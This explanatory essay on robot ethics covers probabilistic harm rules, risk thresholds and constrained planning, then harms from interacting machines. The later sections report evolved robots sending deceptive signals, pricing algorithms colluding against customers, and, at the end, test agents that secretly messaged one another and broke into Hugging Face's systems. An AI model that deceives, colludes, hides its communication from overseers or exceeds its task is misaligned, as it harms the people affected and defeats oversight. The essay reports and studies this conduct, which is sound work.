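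| Hitman | Victim | Value | Probability if robot shoots | Value × probability | Probability if robot holds fire | Value × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead | Dead | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dead | Wounded | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dead | Unhurt | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.560 | 0 | 0 |
| Wounded | Dead | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Wounded | Wounded | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Wounded | Unhurt | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.162 | 0 | 0 |
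| Unhurt | Dead | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.014 | 0.70 | 0.140 |
| Unhurt | Wounded | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.012 | 0.20 | 0.120 |
| Unhurt | Unhurt | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.10 | 0.100 |
| **Total** | | | **1.00** | **0.764** | **1.00** | **0.360** |

Shooting has the higher expected value, 0.764 against 0.36, so the robot shoots.

This result depends on how much each person counts. Keeping the victim unhurt adds 0.8 to the value of an outcome, while keeping the hitman unhurt adds only 0.2. If each added 0.5, and a wound halved that amount, holding fire would score 0.60 and shooting about 0.55. Shooting leads to slightly more deaths on average, 0.78 per incident compared with 0.70, because the robot usually kills the hitman and sometimes fails to save the victim. Many people would still favour the victim, since the hitman created the danger, but the First Law doesn't include that preference. The person who wrote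 the table added it.

The table also applies only if the robot has identified the hitman correctly. He might instead be an actor with a prop gun. In that case, holding fire is worth 1.0 because nobody gets hurt, and shooting is worth 0.84, assuming the robot has the same chances of killing, wounding or missing him. With these values, the robot should shoot whenever the chance that he is a real hitman is above about 28%, so at 30% it would shoot him even though he was probably harmless.

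Hibbard favours numerical values because they can resolve conflicts between rules. He also warns against letting an AI system make serious decisions if it lacks the experience to estimate the probabilities. Experience would help the robot tell actors from hitmen, but it would not change the 28% figure, which follows from the values and the robot's accuracy with a gun.

### Giving safety absolute priority

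Designers could try to prevent such trades by keeping lexical priority, the strict ranking in Asimov's laws. The simplest way to do this with numbers is to give a death an infinite negative value.

The philosopher Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, explains why treating harm as infinitely bad fails. Suppose a doctor has three medicines that cure a fatal disease, but each may trigger a fatal reaction, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. Infinity multiplied by any of these is still infinity, so all three medicines have the same expected value, and the doctor has no reason to choose the safest.

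A better method is to keep a separate score for each kind of harm and compare the scores for the worst harm first, using the next score only to break a tie. A death scores (−1, 0) and a headache scores (0, −1). The medicines have expected scores of (−0.2, 0), (−0.01, 0) and (−0.00000001, 0), so the doctor chooses the third.

However, the second score matters only when the first scores are equal. Suppose a friend has a headache, and driving to the pharmacy for painkillers has a 0.00000001 probability of killing someone. The drive scores (−0.00000001, 0) and staying at home scores (0, −1), so the rule forbids the drive, and would even if a million friends had headaches.

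A robot that follows Asimov's laws would rank obedience and self-protection below avoiding harm to people. Suppose the tea robot's owner tells it to use the hallway, where it has a two-in-a-million chance of injuring someone. If the chance in the dining room is one in a million, the robot must disobey, and it would have to do so even if the difference were one in a trillion. The Second Law would apply only when two actions had exactly equal risks, and the Third only when they also tied on obedience. The NAO robots avoided this because their Ethical Layer used a threshold instead of a strict priority, and considered orders once the person's safety score rose above 0.75.

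Strict priority also conflicts with the theory behind Hibbard's numbers. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that expected values can represent any preferences that meet four conditions. One of these, continuity, concerns three outcomes, such as an injured child, a slow delivery and a quick delivery. It requires some gamble between the worst and the best to be exactly as good as the middle one. The tea robot with the penalty of 100 meets this condition, because its two routes tie when the chance of hitting the child is 6%. Under strict priority the routes never tie, because any chance of injury above zero makes the hallway worse than the dining room, and a chance of zero makes it better.

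Martin Smith does not find it obvious that moral values must satisfy continuity, so the theorem does not refute strict priority. But the theorem means designers cannot express this priority on a single scale of finite numbers and apply it to every possible risk.

Another option is to cap the total weight of lesser harms. If the first headache counts as 1, the second as ½, the third as ¼ and so on, the total never reaches 2. A death that counts as 2 would then outweigh any number of headaches, but a tiny chance of a death could still be worth taking to cure one headache. Smith objects that this places different values on different people's wellbeing. The millionth person's headache would count for almost nothing just because many other people had headaches too.

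### How small risks add up

A risk threshold allows the lower-priority rules to affect what the robot does, because it may follow orders as long as the risk of harm stays below a limit. Suppose the limit is a 1% chance of killing someone. Any real limit would have to be much lower, but the arithmetic works the same way.

An act with a 0.9% chance of causing a death passes. If the robot performs 100 such acts and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one death is:

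1 − 0.991¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.60, or about 60%

To keep the total risk of harm from 100 acts below 1%, the designers would have to limit the risk of each act to about 0.01%. For 10,000 acts, the limit would be about 0.0001%. So a sensible limit for one act depends on how many acts the robot will perform, which its designers may not know.

The result also depends on what counts as one act. Suppose a robot has a 1.8% chance of killing someone if it crosses a crowded hall. If its software treats the crossing as a single act, the robot may not start. If the software plans each half separately, each has a risk of about 0.9%, and the robot may cross the whole hall. Planning software often works in very short steps, so almost any journey could pass a limit applied to one step at a time, and the robot would evade the rule without anyone intending it.

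### The argument from two skiers

Michael Smith and Jackson (2006) used this problem in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* to argue against absolutist rules, which forbid a kind of action whatever the consequences. Tarsney sets out their main example in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*.

Two skiers are heading down different parts of a mountain. Each will trigger an avalanche that kills ten people unless a marksman shoots that skier. Under the marksman's moral theory, he should kill a deliberate attacker to save others, but must never kill someone who poses a threat by accident. He does not know whether the skiers understand what they are doing.

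Suppose the theory allows him to shoot a skier if the chance that the skier is innocent is below 10%, and that chance is 9% for each of two skiers, independently. The theory then allows him to shoot each skier, judged separately. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.91², or about 17%, so the theory forbids shooting both as a single act.

The marksman might also be able to kill both skiers with one bullet. It would be odd to let him use two bullets but not one, since the skiers face the same risk either way.

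In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) extends the argument to every theory that gives one consideration lexical priority over another. He relies on the principle "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If it is right to do A whether or not one does B, and right to do B whether or not one does A, then it is right to do both. The words "whether or not" exclude cases where one act changes the other's effect. For example, cutting either of two wires might defuse a bomb, while cutting both sets it off. Shooting one skier does not change the risk of shooting the other, so a threshold theory violates the principle.

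Defenders of threshold theories also have to justify the number they choose. Tarsney asks why a 27% chance of breaking a promise should be entirely acceptable when a 28% chance is strictly forbidden. He says Jackson and Smith (2016) also object, in *The Implementation Problem for Deontology*, that any such threshold is arbitrary.

### Which risks belong together?

Hawley (2008), in *Moral absolutism defended*, and Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) replied to the 2006 paper. Tarsney reports that both replies defended versions of the threshold view. The defence has to explain which risks should be added together, and there are several possible answers.

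One answer is to group acts by the person who performs them. Once the marksman has shot the first skier, the second shot would take his total risk over the limit, so he may no longer fire it. This removes the contradiction, but Huemer argues that it would also rule out criminal courts. Suppose the limit on the risk of punishing an innocent person is 1%, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousand times smaller, or one in 100,000. Over a million convictions, they would still punish ten innocent people on average, so the policy as a whole would be far over the limit.

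Grouping by person also makes the rule depend on history. In Huemer's example, a jury that has already convicted a defendant with a 4% chance of innocence might need stronger evidence in its next case than a new jury would. A robot with a lifetime risk budget would have the same problem. After a risky morning, it might refuse to fetch help for someone in the afternoon, while an identical new robot would go. If all the robots of one model shared a budget, a resident's chance of getting help could depend on what robots in other cities had done that day.

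Aboodi, Borer and Enoch instead base the limit on what each person is entitled to object to. Each skier faces a 9% risk of being killed while innocent, which is within the limit whether the marksman uses one bullet or two. This approach works well when each act endangers someone different, but less well when several acts endanger the same person, as a care-home robot might if it passed the same resident every day.

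Huemer raises another difficulty. He imagines a soldier in a just war who has three ways to end it, each of which would save many more lives than it cost. Suppose no innocent person may face more than a 10% risk of being killed:

| Tactic | Highest risk to any innocent person | Expected innocent deaths | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may be a non-combatant | 10.1% | 0.101 | No |
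| Bomb a building of 500 people, with a 10% chance that all are innocent | 10% | 50 | Yes |
| Let a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile | 10% | 1,000,000 | Yes |

The rule forbids the least harmful tactic and permits the worst, which is certain to kill a million innocent people. Random selection keeps each person's risk low without saving anybody. Designers could add a limit on total deaths, but they would then have to decide again which acts to count together.

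Tarsney argues that a rule should assess the risks of each choice separately, and that someone who can control two outcomes independently has two choices even if a single movement determines both. Killing both skiers with one bullet would then be two permitted choices. But if the marksman could only shoot both or neither, he would have one choice with a 17% risk, and the theory would forbid it. So he would be allowed to fire that bullet only if he could also have used two. Tarsney accepts this as a serious drawback of his view.

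Tarsney also shows how hard it is to avoid such drawbacks. Most people would accept a 1% risk of killing one innocent person in order to save ten. A person who took that risk 1,000 times, with different people each time, would almost certainly kill someone. It seems irrelevant whether the acts are spread over a lifetime, done all at once, or triggered by a single button. But if pressing that button is acceptable, killing exactly ten innocent people for certain to save 10,000 seems equally acceptable, which an absolutist must deny. Tarsney thinks an absolutist's least bad option is to reject the step from 1,000 separate choices to a single one.

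That defence is especially weak for robots. A manufacturer that installs the same risk limit in 1,000 robots knows roughly how many dangerous acts will follow. The acts may look separate when each robot is considered alone, but they all result from the manufacturer's one choice, so the manufacturer has good reason to judge the limit by its total effect.

### Other ways to keep an absolute rule

An absolutist could forbid only intended harm. An agent may know what it intends even when it does not know what will happen, so the theory would not have to forbid every act with a small risk of an accident. Huemer replies that the agent may still be unsure whether the person it intends to harm is innocent. The tea robot has a similar problem in the dark hallway, where it intends to roll over a shape that may be a child.

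Tarsney tries to derive a threshold from a principle called stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some level. Suppose a man has tickets to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Keeping a promise ranks above any enjoyment, and breaking one ranks below any loss. If the chance that he promised is 50% or more, painting dominates going to the game. At 49% it does not, because he has a 51% chance of enjoying the game without breaking a promise, and painting has only a 49% chance of an outcome at least that good.

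This gives the 50% threshold a justification, but that threshold would be alarmingly high for a robot that might kill someone. Tarsney acknowledges that a judge should worry about punishing a defendant who has a 49% chance of being innocent. He presents the result as a minimum standard. An absolutist may add stricter ones, but the argument does not determine what they should be.

Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, proves that the problem is not limited to rules that set a limit on probability. It also affects other rules that judge each act only by its own possible outcomes and their probabilities. Such a rule cannot do all four of these things together: always give a verdict, allow some risks, forbid others even though the harm is not certain, and treat morally equivalent acts alike. This holds at least when allowed acts can add up to a forbidden risk.

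Lee-Stronach proposes that the verdict on an act should also depend on the available alternatives. For example, a rule could forbid any act that fails to minimise a certain kind of wrong. Winfield's rescue robot followed a rule of this form when it picked the action least dangerous to the person. But if the wrong to be minimised is the probability of harm, the smallest difference in risk again decides the verdict.

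Martin Smith suggests ignoring risks below a very small threshold while keeping strict priority for larger ones. He warns that this can destabilise the whole method. His example is an enormous pile of identical pills, one of them poisoned. Suppose there are 100 million pills and the robot ignores any outcome with a probability below one in 50 million. If it lists each pill as a separate outcome, every outcome, harmless or not, falls below the threshold, and the robot has nothing left to compare. Smith proposes ignoring abnormal outcomes instead of merely improbable ones. Picking the poisoned pill would take no abnormal event, so the robot presumably could not ignore it. A designer would still need a way to measure abnormality.

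Huemer proposes giving up lexical priority. If a reason against an act has weight *W* when harm is certain, it has weight *p* × *W* when the probability of harm is *p*. This avoids the grouping problem, because a hundred acts that each carry a 0.9% risk count as 0.9 × *W* whether the robot judges them separately or together. But it also turns the rule against harm into a penalty that a large enough gain can outweigh. Huemer accepts this and argues that *W* can be great enough that only extreme circumstances would outweigh it.

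### How engineers set limits on harm

Engineers often describe a robot's task as a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads to each next state, and a reward for every step. A policy assigns an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, to each state. An ordinary planner looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

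In a constrained Markov decision process, each step also has a cost, such as the number of people injured, and the planner must keep the expected total cost within a limit *d*:

Maximise *E*[total reward], subject to *E*[total cost] ≤ *d*

Rewards and injuries are counted separately, so nobody has to guess in advance how many deliveries an injury is worth. Many solution methods still use a penalty internally, raising it when the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it when the policy is below the limit.

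Suppose the tea robot earns 10 points for using the hallway and 4 for the dining room, and the hallway has a 5% chance of an injury. If the limit is 0.01 expected injuries per journey, the robot's best policy is to use the hallway at random on one journey in five. The average injury rate is then 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, which meets the limit, and the average reward is (0.2 × 10) + (0.8 × 4) = 5.2. But each hallway journey still has five times the permitted risk, so the random choice spreads the danger without removing it, as in Huemer's third tactic.

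A limit on average harm can also permit a robot to do something that is certain to injure someone, if the situation is rare enough. Suppose a resident falls asleep on the hallway floor on one day in 200. A robot that ran into him and injured him every time would cause an average of 0.005 injuries a day, which is within a limit of 0.01.

A chance constraint limits the probability that any harm occurs:

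*P*(at least one injury) ≤ *δ*

Here *δ* (delta) is the highest acceptable probability of harm. A limit on this probability can be weaker than a limit on expected injuries, because it is the same whether one person or ten would be hurt. A 1% chance of an accident that injures ten people satisfies *δ* = 0.01, but the expected number of injuries is 0.1. If the expected number of injuries over a year is at most 0.01, the chance of any injury that year is also at most 1%.

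The period a risk limit covers is as important as the percentage. A 1% limit for a year is much stricter than a 1% limit for each journey. If the robot replans after every room and gets a fresh 1% allowance each time, its total risk over a day can be far higher than 1%. Designers can prevent this by carrying forward the risk already taken, but that gives the robot a risk budget, which has the drawbacks Huemer describes for juries.

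Other methods limit the worst cases. The most common measure is conditional value at risk, the average harm in a chosen share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1%. In an example with invented harm scores, Route A causes one severe injury in 100 journeys, scored at 100, and Route B causes five minor injuries in 100 journeys, scored at 20 each.

| Measure | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm per journey | 1 | 1 |
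| Chance of any injury | 1% | 5% |
| Average harm in the worst 1% of journeys | 100 | 20 |

A limit on average harm treats the routes alike. A 2% chance constraint allows only Route A, and a limit of 50 on the worst 1% of journeys allows only Route B. Choosing a measure is therefore also an ethical choice between fewer injuries and less serious ones. Designers can combine the measures, but a combination may leave the robot with no acceptable route, so they have to decide what it should do in that case.

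These limits apply to the harms the model predicts. A robot that learns by trial and error may also exceed them while it learns, even if its final policy stays within them. This is one reason to do early training in simulation.

### Why a rule against harm needs probabilities

A simple rule such as "never drive into a person" still depends on probability, even though it does not mention it. The robot has to decide whether there is a person in front of it, and its camera provides only uncertain evidence. If the software reports a person when it is more than 50% confident, the rule already contains a risk threshold. The tea robot would treat the shape on the rug as a cushion, because it is only 5% confident that the shape is a child. The designers would have hidden the probability in the vision software, where people checking the ethical rule might not look for it.

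A robot relies even more on probabilities to follow the First Law's inaction clause. To know whether doing nothing would allow someone to come to harm, it has to predict what that person will do and whether it could help in time.

Probabilities also give a robot a reason to find out more. Earlier, the tea robot compared only two actions, taking the hallway for an expected 5 points or the dining room for 4. Suppose it can also stop and shine a light on the rug, at a cost of 1 point. If the shape is a cushion, the robot takes the hallway and ends up with 9 points. If it is a child, the robot goes around and ends up with 3. The expected value of looking is:

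(0.95 × 9) + (0.05 × 3) = 8.55 + 0.15 = 8.7

Looking is much better than either of the other actions, and if the light always reveals a child, the robot hits nobody. So in this case the robot made the dangerous decision because it didn't have the option to look, not because it used probabilities. However, looking is not always possible. The robot police officer may have no time to check whether the gun is real.

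### Probability and trust

Even accurate calculations may not make a robot trustworthy. In The Conversation's *Beyond Asimov*, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers writes that earning trust takes extensive experience, but a single bad decision can destroy it. Each action also shows people how the robot makes decisions.

One objection to maximising expected value, or utility, is that it can damage trust. Suppose a family learns that the tea robot knowingly took a 5% risk of hitting their child to deliver tea sooner. Even if the shape was a cushion and nobody was hurt, they now know that the robot will endanger the child when it calculates that the expected benefit outweighs the expected harm. They may stop using the robot or keep the child away from it, and the time it saved will not make up for that. Kuipers suggests that robots of the same kind, if they share the same software, could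 also share the trust that one of them earns or loses, in which case one robot's decision could damage trust in thousands of others.

A defender of expected value can reply that the robot should include the loss of trust in its calculation, for example by counting the family's confidence as worth 1,000 points before it uses the hallway. This is a good reply in principle, but the effects on trust are hard to estimate because they appear later and may involve people the robot never meets. The reply also gives the robot a reason to behave well only when someone might find out, and a robot that would take the hallway whenever the family was out of the room would not deserve their trust.

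A firm rule makes behaviour easier to predict, and Kuipers thinks simple rules are useful when a robot has no time to deliberate, such as when a child runs into traffic. But he does not think any simple, fixed set of rules is adequate. He wants robots to learn from feedback, explain their decisions and understand criticism. Rigid rules can also destroy trust, because few people would rely on a robot that refused to fetch medicine when the journey had a one-in-100-million chance of killing someone.

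### Wrong estimates and wrong values

When a probabilistic robot hurts someone, the cause may be a wrong estimate, a wrong value or bad luck. Suppose the tea robot estimates a 5% chance that the shape is a child, goes down the hallway and hits a child.

The estimate may have been wrong. If shapes like this one turn out to be children 20% of the time, the hallway's true expected value was (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × −90) = −10. With the right probability, the robot would have gone around without any change to its values. The remedy is a better camera, more varied training data or a more cautious estimate.

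But if 5% was the right figure, better estimates of the same evidence would not have changed the decision. With a penalty of 100, the robot accepts any risk below 6%. If people find that unacceptable, the robot needs a higher penalty or a stricter limit. A better camera alone would make the dangerous situation less common, but the robot would still accept a 5% risk whenever it remained unsure.

Investigators cannot tell from one accident which of these explanations is right, because even if a 5% estimate is correct, the shape will sometimes be a child. They would have to collect many cases in which the robot estimated the chance at about 5% and count how often there was a child. If there was a child in about one case in 20, the estimates were sound and the dispute is about values. This check is practical for a risk of 5%, but confirming a risk of one in a million may take many millions of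 journeys.

Stricter values cannot make up for every wrong estimate. If the robot has never seen a crawling child and puts the probability that one is in its path at zero, any finite penalty for hitting the child is multiplied by zero, and the robot drives on. Neither a risk threshold nor strict priority for human safety would stop it.

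## What changes when robots and people affect one another?

A robot that never breaks its own rule can still help cause harm, because the harm may come from the combined actions of several robots and people. Robots that compete for points can evolve to mislead one another, and machines can cooperate in ways that harm people outside their group. The evidence comes mainly from simulated robots, pricing software and language-model agents. In July 2026, hundreds of language-model agents attacked a real company.

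### Harm that no single robot can see

In Asimov's novel *The Naked Sun*, a roboticist named Leebig uses two robots to poison the planet Solaria's head of security. One robot poisons a drink that it believes someone will throw away, and the other serves the drink without knowing about the poison. The laws stop neither robot, because neither knows that its action will cause harm, as Fandom's *The Naked Sun* explains. The detective, Elijah Baley, realises that the same gap could allow robots to fight wars. Leebig has been working on spaceships with robot brains that would not expect to find people aboard other ships, and so could destroy those ships without hesitation.

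The two robots together knew enough to prevent the crime, since one knew that the drink contained poison and the other knew that a man was about to drink it. A warning label on the glass would have prevented the poisoning, but Leebig could have ordered the first robot not to add one, and it would have obeyed because it saw no danger. A ban on putting poison in any drink would have stopped this plan, but Leebig could then have divided the job into more steps, with one robot filling an unmarked bottle and another pouring from it.

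No murderer is needed for this kind of failure. Suppose two delivery robots, each 1.1 metres wide, work in a care home with a corridor 3 metres wide. A resident's wheelchair needs 0.9 metres to get through, so each robot has a rule that it must leave at least that much space when it parks. The space left is:

One robot: 3 − 1.1 = 1.9 metres

Two robots on opposite sides: 3 − 1.1 − 1.1 = 0.8 metres

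Either robot alone leaves more than twice the space required, but together they trap the resident. This could happen if each robot compares its own width with the corridor's width on a stored map and ignores anything else in the corridor. It could also happen if both robots measure the corridor at the same time, find it empty and then park.

If each robot spends 10% of its time parked in that stretch, independently of the other, both will be there and block the corridor about 1% of the time, or 14 minutes a day. An engineer who tested one robot at a time would never see this blockage.

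The simplest remedy is to let robots park only along the left-hand wall. The corridor then stays 1.9 metres wide however many robots are in it, and they don't need to communicate. But this rule doesn't account for a laundry trolley that someone leaves on the right. A rule that 0.9 metres must always stay free would cover the trolley, but no robot can guarantee that by parking carefully, because the trolley may arrive later. The robot would also need a duty to move when something else narrows the gap, which is a small version of the First Law's inaction clause.

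People change the risk too, because they adjust to the robots around them. In a hypothetical case, a robot fails to stop in one of every 1,000 encounters. While residents are wary of it, they step aside in 99% of those failures, so it hits someone in one encounter in 100,000. After a few months of good service, they stop watching it and step aside in only half of the failures. The robot now hits someone in one encounter in 2,000, which is fifty times as often, even though its controller hasn't changed.

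### Evolved robots that send misleading signals

In the corridor, neither robot gains anything by blocking the other. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) studied robots that have something to compete for in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*.

The simulated robots searched a 3-metre-square arena for "food". The food and a "poison" source gave off the same red light, and a robot could tell them apart only when it reached the coloured paper underneath. Every twentieth of a second, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost one if it was at the poison. Each robot could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. There was no penalty for using the light, and it had no meaning at the start because the robots' controllers began with random connections.

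A robot that helped others find the food could lose its own place there, because only eight of the ten robots in a group could feed at once and they sometimes pushed one another away.

The researchers evolved 100 groups of 10 robots for 500 generations. They varied two conditions. The robots in a group were either identical copies or unrelated, and selection worked either on individuals or on groups. Under individual selection, the best 20% of robots became parents. Under group selection, every robot in the best 20% of groups did, including the poor performers. The researchers ran each of the four combinations 20 times with the lights and 20 times without:

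| Robots in each group | Selection of | Effect of having lights on the group's score |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | Groups | Higher |
| Identical | Individuals | Higher |
| Unrelated | Groups | Higher |
| Unrelated | Individuals | Lower |

When identical robots evolved under group selection, they developed two useful signals. In 12 of the 20 populations they lit up near the food and drove towards blue light. In the other eight they tended to light up near the poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue light.

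Unrelated robots under individual selection tended to light up when they were far from the food, yet in 17 of the 20 populations robots still drove towards the light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that this happened in two stages. Early on, the robots flashed at random, and because they gathered at the food, there was more blue light there. Selection therefore favoured driving towards blue light, since it helped robots find food. Once most robots did this, a robot that flashed away from the food drew its rivals away and had more room to feed.

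The researchers rewarded each robot for its own time at a crowded food source, so each robot benefited when a rival stayed away. They never rewarded false signals directly. The same controllers, arena and lights produced honest signals when the robots' interests coincided, so the incentive is the most likely cause of the false ones. When the team ran evolved controllers in physical robots, the robots behaved as the simulated ones had.

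Robots that signalled honestly did not always settle on the better signal. Groups that marked the food scored about 260 on average, compared with 197 for groups that marked the poison, but none of the populations of identical robots under group selection switched signals in the last 200 generations. A robot that began marking the food while the others still fled from blue light would have driven them away from the food. A group of robots could get stuck with a poor convention in the same way, even when every member would benefit from an available alternative.

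### Robots that hide what they know

In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) looked more closely at unrelated robots under individual selection. They again evolved 100 groups of 10 robots for 500 generations, in 20 separate populations.

In the first experiment, the researchers made every robot flash at random half the time. The flashes revealed the robots' positions, though they carried no message. As the robots became better at finding food and staying near it, the light there grew brighter, and other robots began to follow the light.

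To measure how much the light revealed, the researchers divided each robot's view into four quarters and ranked them from brightest to darkest. They then counted how often the food lay in each. If *p*₁ to *p*₄ are those four proportions, the information is:

*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + *p*₃ ln *p*₃ + *p*₄ ln *p*₄)

*I* = (1.39 − *H*) / 1.39

*H* measures uncertainty about where the food is. Its highest possible value is 1.39, when the food is equally likely to be in any quarter. *I* is therefore 0 when the light gives no information about where the food is, and 1 when it shows exactly which quarter the food is in.

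In the second experiment, the robots' use of the light could evolve. Information about the food's location rose to a peak of 0.12 at generation 16. The value would be 0.12 if, for example, the food lay in the brightest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the others 16% of the time. Crowding at the food then put robots that lit up while feeding at a disadvantage. Information fell steeply until about generation 46, and from generation 53 the robots were less likely to light up near the food than near the poison.

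The robots did not all stop lighting up near the food. In the last 10 generations, 61.5% never lit up there, but 11.2% did so more than half the time. Mitri and colleagues explain that concealment weakened the selection pressure that had produced it. As the light became less informative, fewer robots followed it, so a robot lost less by lighting up while feeding. Selection then removed robots that did this only slowly, while mutation kept producing new ones.

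The team checked this explanation by cutting the mutation rate to a hundredth of its previous level halfway through. Robots then lit up near the food a third less often, as expected. But they had also become better at finding the food, so more of them were near it, and the light revealed its location about as much as before.

### Does "deception" fit machines without intentions?

People usually call something deception only if the deceiver intends to create a false belief. The 2007 robots could not have intended this. Each controller had 30 connections between its sensors and outputs, and a memory of food or poison that faded within seconds. It had no representation of other robots' beliefs or its own.

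Biologists define deception by a signal's effects. A signal is deceptive if receivers normally benefit from responding to it, and the sender gains by using it when the response will hurt them. The misleading lights of the 2007 robots meet this definition. The 2009 robots mostly did not signal, which is closer to keeping a good fishing spot secret than to giving someone wrong directions.

The biological sense of deception, which does not require intent, is more useful for a rule that protects people. Suppose two companies run delivery robots in the same hospital, each robot shows a green light when a lift is free, and evolution selects the robots that make the most deliveries. The robots might evolve to show green at lifts that are out of order, because this diverts their rivals. A nurse who follows the light with a patient on a trolley loses the same amount of time whether or not the robot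 intended to deceive. A rule against intentional deceit would not cover such a robot, but a rule that robots may show green only when the lift is free would, and an inspector could check it by comparing the lights with the lifts.

Intention still matters for predicting what a machine will do next. The evolved robots could not invent a new lie when circumstances changed, because a new signal had to arise by mutation and spread over generations. A machine that can work out what someone else will believe can invent a new lie without waiting for evolution.

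### When evolved robots help one another

Biologists separate two kinds of helping. As Floreano and Keller define them, cooperation benefits both the helper and the one it helps, and altruism costs the helper something. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed a rule for when altruism should spread:

*r* × *b* > *c*

Here *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the recipient and *r* is how closely related they are, from 0 for strangers to 1 for identical copies. Natural selection can favor helping a relative because the relative may carry the same genes.

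Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, tested the rule on simulated robots that pushed food items to a white wall. One output of each robot's controller determined whether it kept the reward and received *c*, or gave it up so that the seven other robots in its group divided *b* equally. If *c* is 2 and *b* is 8, the rule predicts that sharing will spread among robots with a relatedness of 0.5, because 0.5 × 8 = 4 is more than 2, and die out among unrelated robots, because 0 × 8 = 0 is less than 2.

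The researchers combined five levels of relatedness (*r*) with five ratios of cost to benefit (*c*/*b*). For each of the 25 combinations, they evolved 20 populations, each with 200 groups of eight robots, for 500 generations. Altruism evolved whenever *r* was greater than *c*/*b*. When the two were equal, robots shared about half the time on average, as they had at the start, and individual populations drifted in either direction. The rule predicted accurately even though single mutations often had large effects and several genes interacted, conditions in which biologists had advised using it with caution.

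In one set of populations, the benefit of sharing was 100 times the sharer's loss, yet unrelated robots still shared almost nothing. Under Hamilton's rule, a person counts as unrelated to every robot, because no person carries a robot's genes. Kin selection therefore doesn't favor robots that accept even a tiny loss to spare someone a great harm. Designers have to select for that behavior themselves, by counting harm to people in the robot's score or by rejecting robots that cause it.

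Unrelated robots can still cooperate when they have no easier way to score. In another experiment, one robot could push a small token, but a large token needed at least two. Floreano and Keller report that robots evolved to push large tokens together in all 20 populations when the arena contained only large tokens. Each large token earned a point for every robot in the group of ten. When the researchers added small tokens, which earned one point for the robot that pushed them, unrelated robots always specialised in those because they were easier. Related robots kept working together on the large ones even though this put them at some disadvantage individually, according to *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* (2024).

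Unrelated robots may even evolve to avoid helping. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* (2016), robots that could not remember the past met random partners from a population of 100. In all 10 simulations they became efficient foragers that hardly ever helped. The best of them helped less often than they did by accident when they could not see their partners.

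### Pricing algorithms that learn not to compete

Evolving robots change over generations, but a learning program can respond to a rival within its own lifetime. Economists have studied this in software that sets prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), reinforcement-learning programs competed as sellers in a simulated market. Each program kept a table of estimates of how profitable each price would be, given the prices all the sellers had charged in the previous round. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tried another at random, and updated the table using the profit it earned.

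The programs could not send messages and nobody told them to cooperate, but they learned to charge more than competing sellers would. Their profits typically reached 70% to 90% on a scale where 0% is the profit from full competition and 100% is the profit from acting as a single monopoly.

The programs kept prices high by punishing discounts. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and the two then gradually returned to the higher price. To see why this works, suppose each seller earns 16 a round when both charge high prices and 10 when both charge low ones. A seller that undercuts the other earns 22 that round. If both then charge low prices for two rounds, undercutting earns 22 + 10 + 10 = 42, while keeping the high price earns 16 + 16 + 16 = 48.

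Learning to do this took hundreds of thousands of rounds in a simple and stable market, so the result does not show that shops' software will do the same. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) looked for an effect at German petrol stations in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only after both had apparently adopted pricing software. The researchers inferred which stations used the software from sudden changes in their pricing, so the evidence is indirect.

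Language models need far less practice. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that models acting as sellers quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Small, seemingly harmless changes in the wording of their instructions affected how far above that level prices rose.

A rule forbidding pricing software from making agreements with competitors would not have prevented any of this, because the simulated sellers made no agreements. Their customers would still have paid more. Unlike the parked robots, each program contributed to the harm by pursuing its own score, but an inspector who read only one program's price table would find it hard to tell a punishment from an ordinary response to a cheaper rival.

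### Groups of language-model agents

Groups of language models can also develop habits that their members did not start with. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had pairs of models repeatedly choose a name from a list. Both models gained points if their choices matched and lost points otherwise, and each model's memory held only its own recent rounds. The population settled on one name without central direction.

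Groups of models settled on some names more often than chance would explain, even when individual models had shown no initial preference. A small group of models that always chose a different name could also make the rest switch to it once the group was large enough. Choosing a name harms nobody, but the same process could spread a habit of ignoring a safety check. Testing each model separately might not reveal the bias or the tipping point.

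These were controlled games with harmless stakes. In July 2026, a much larger group of agents formed that nobody had planned.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, including a research model it did not intend to release. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone on its own task. Some of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

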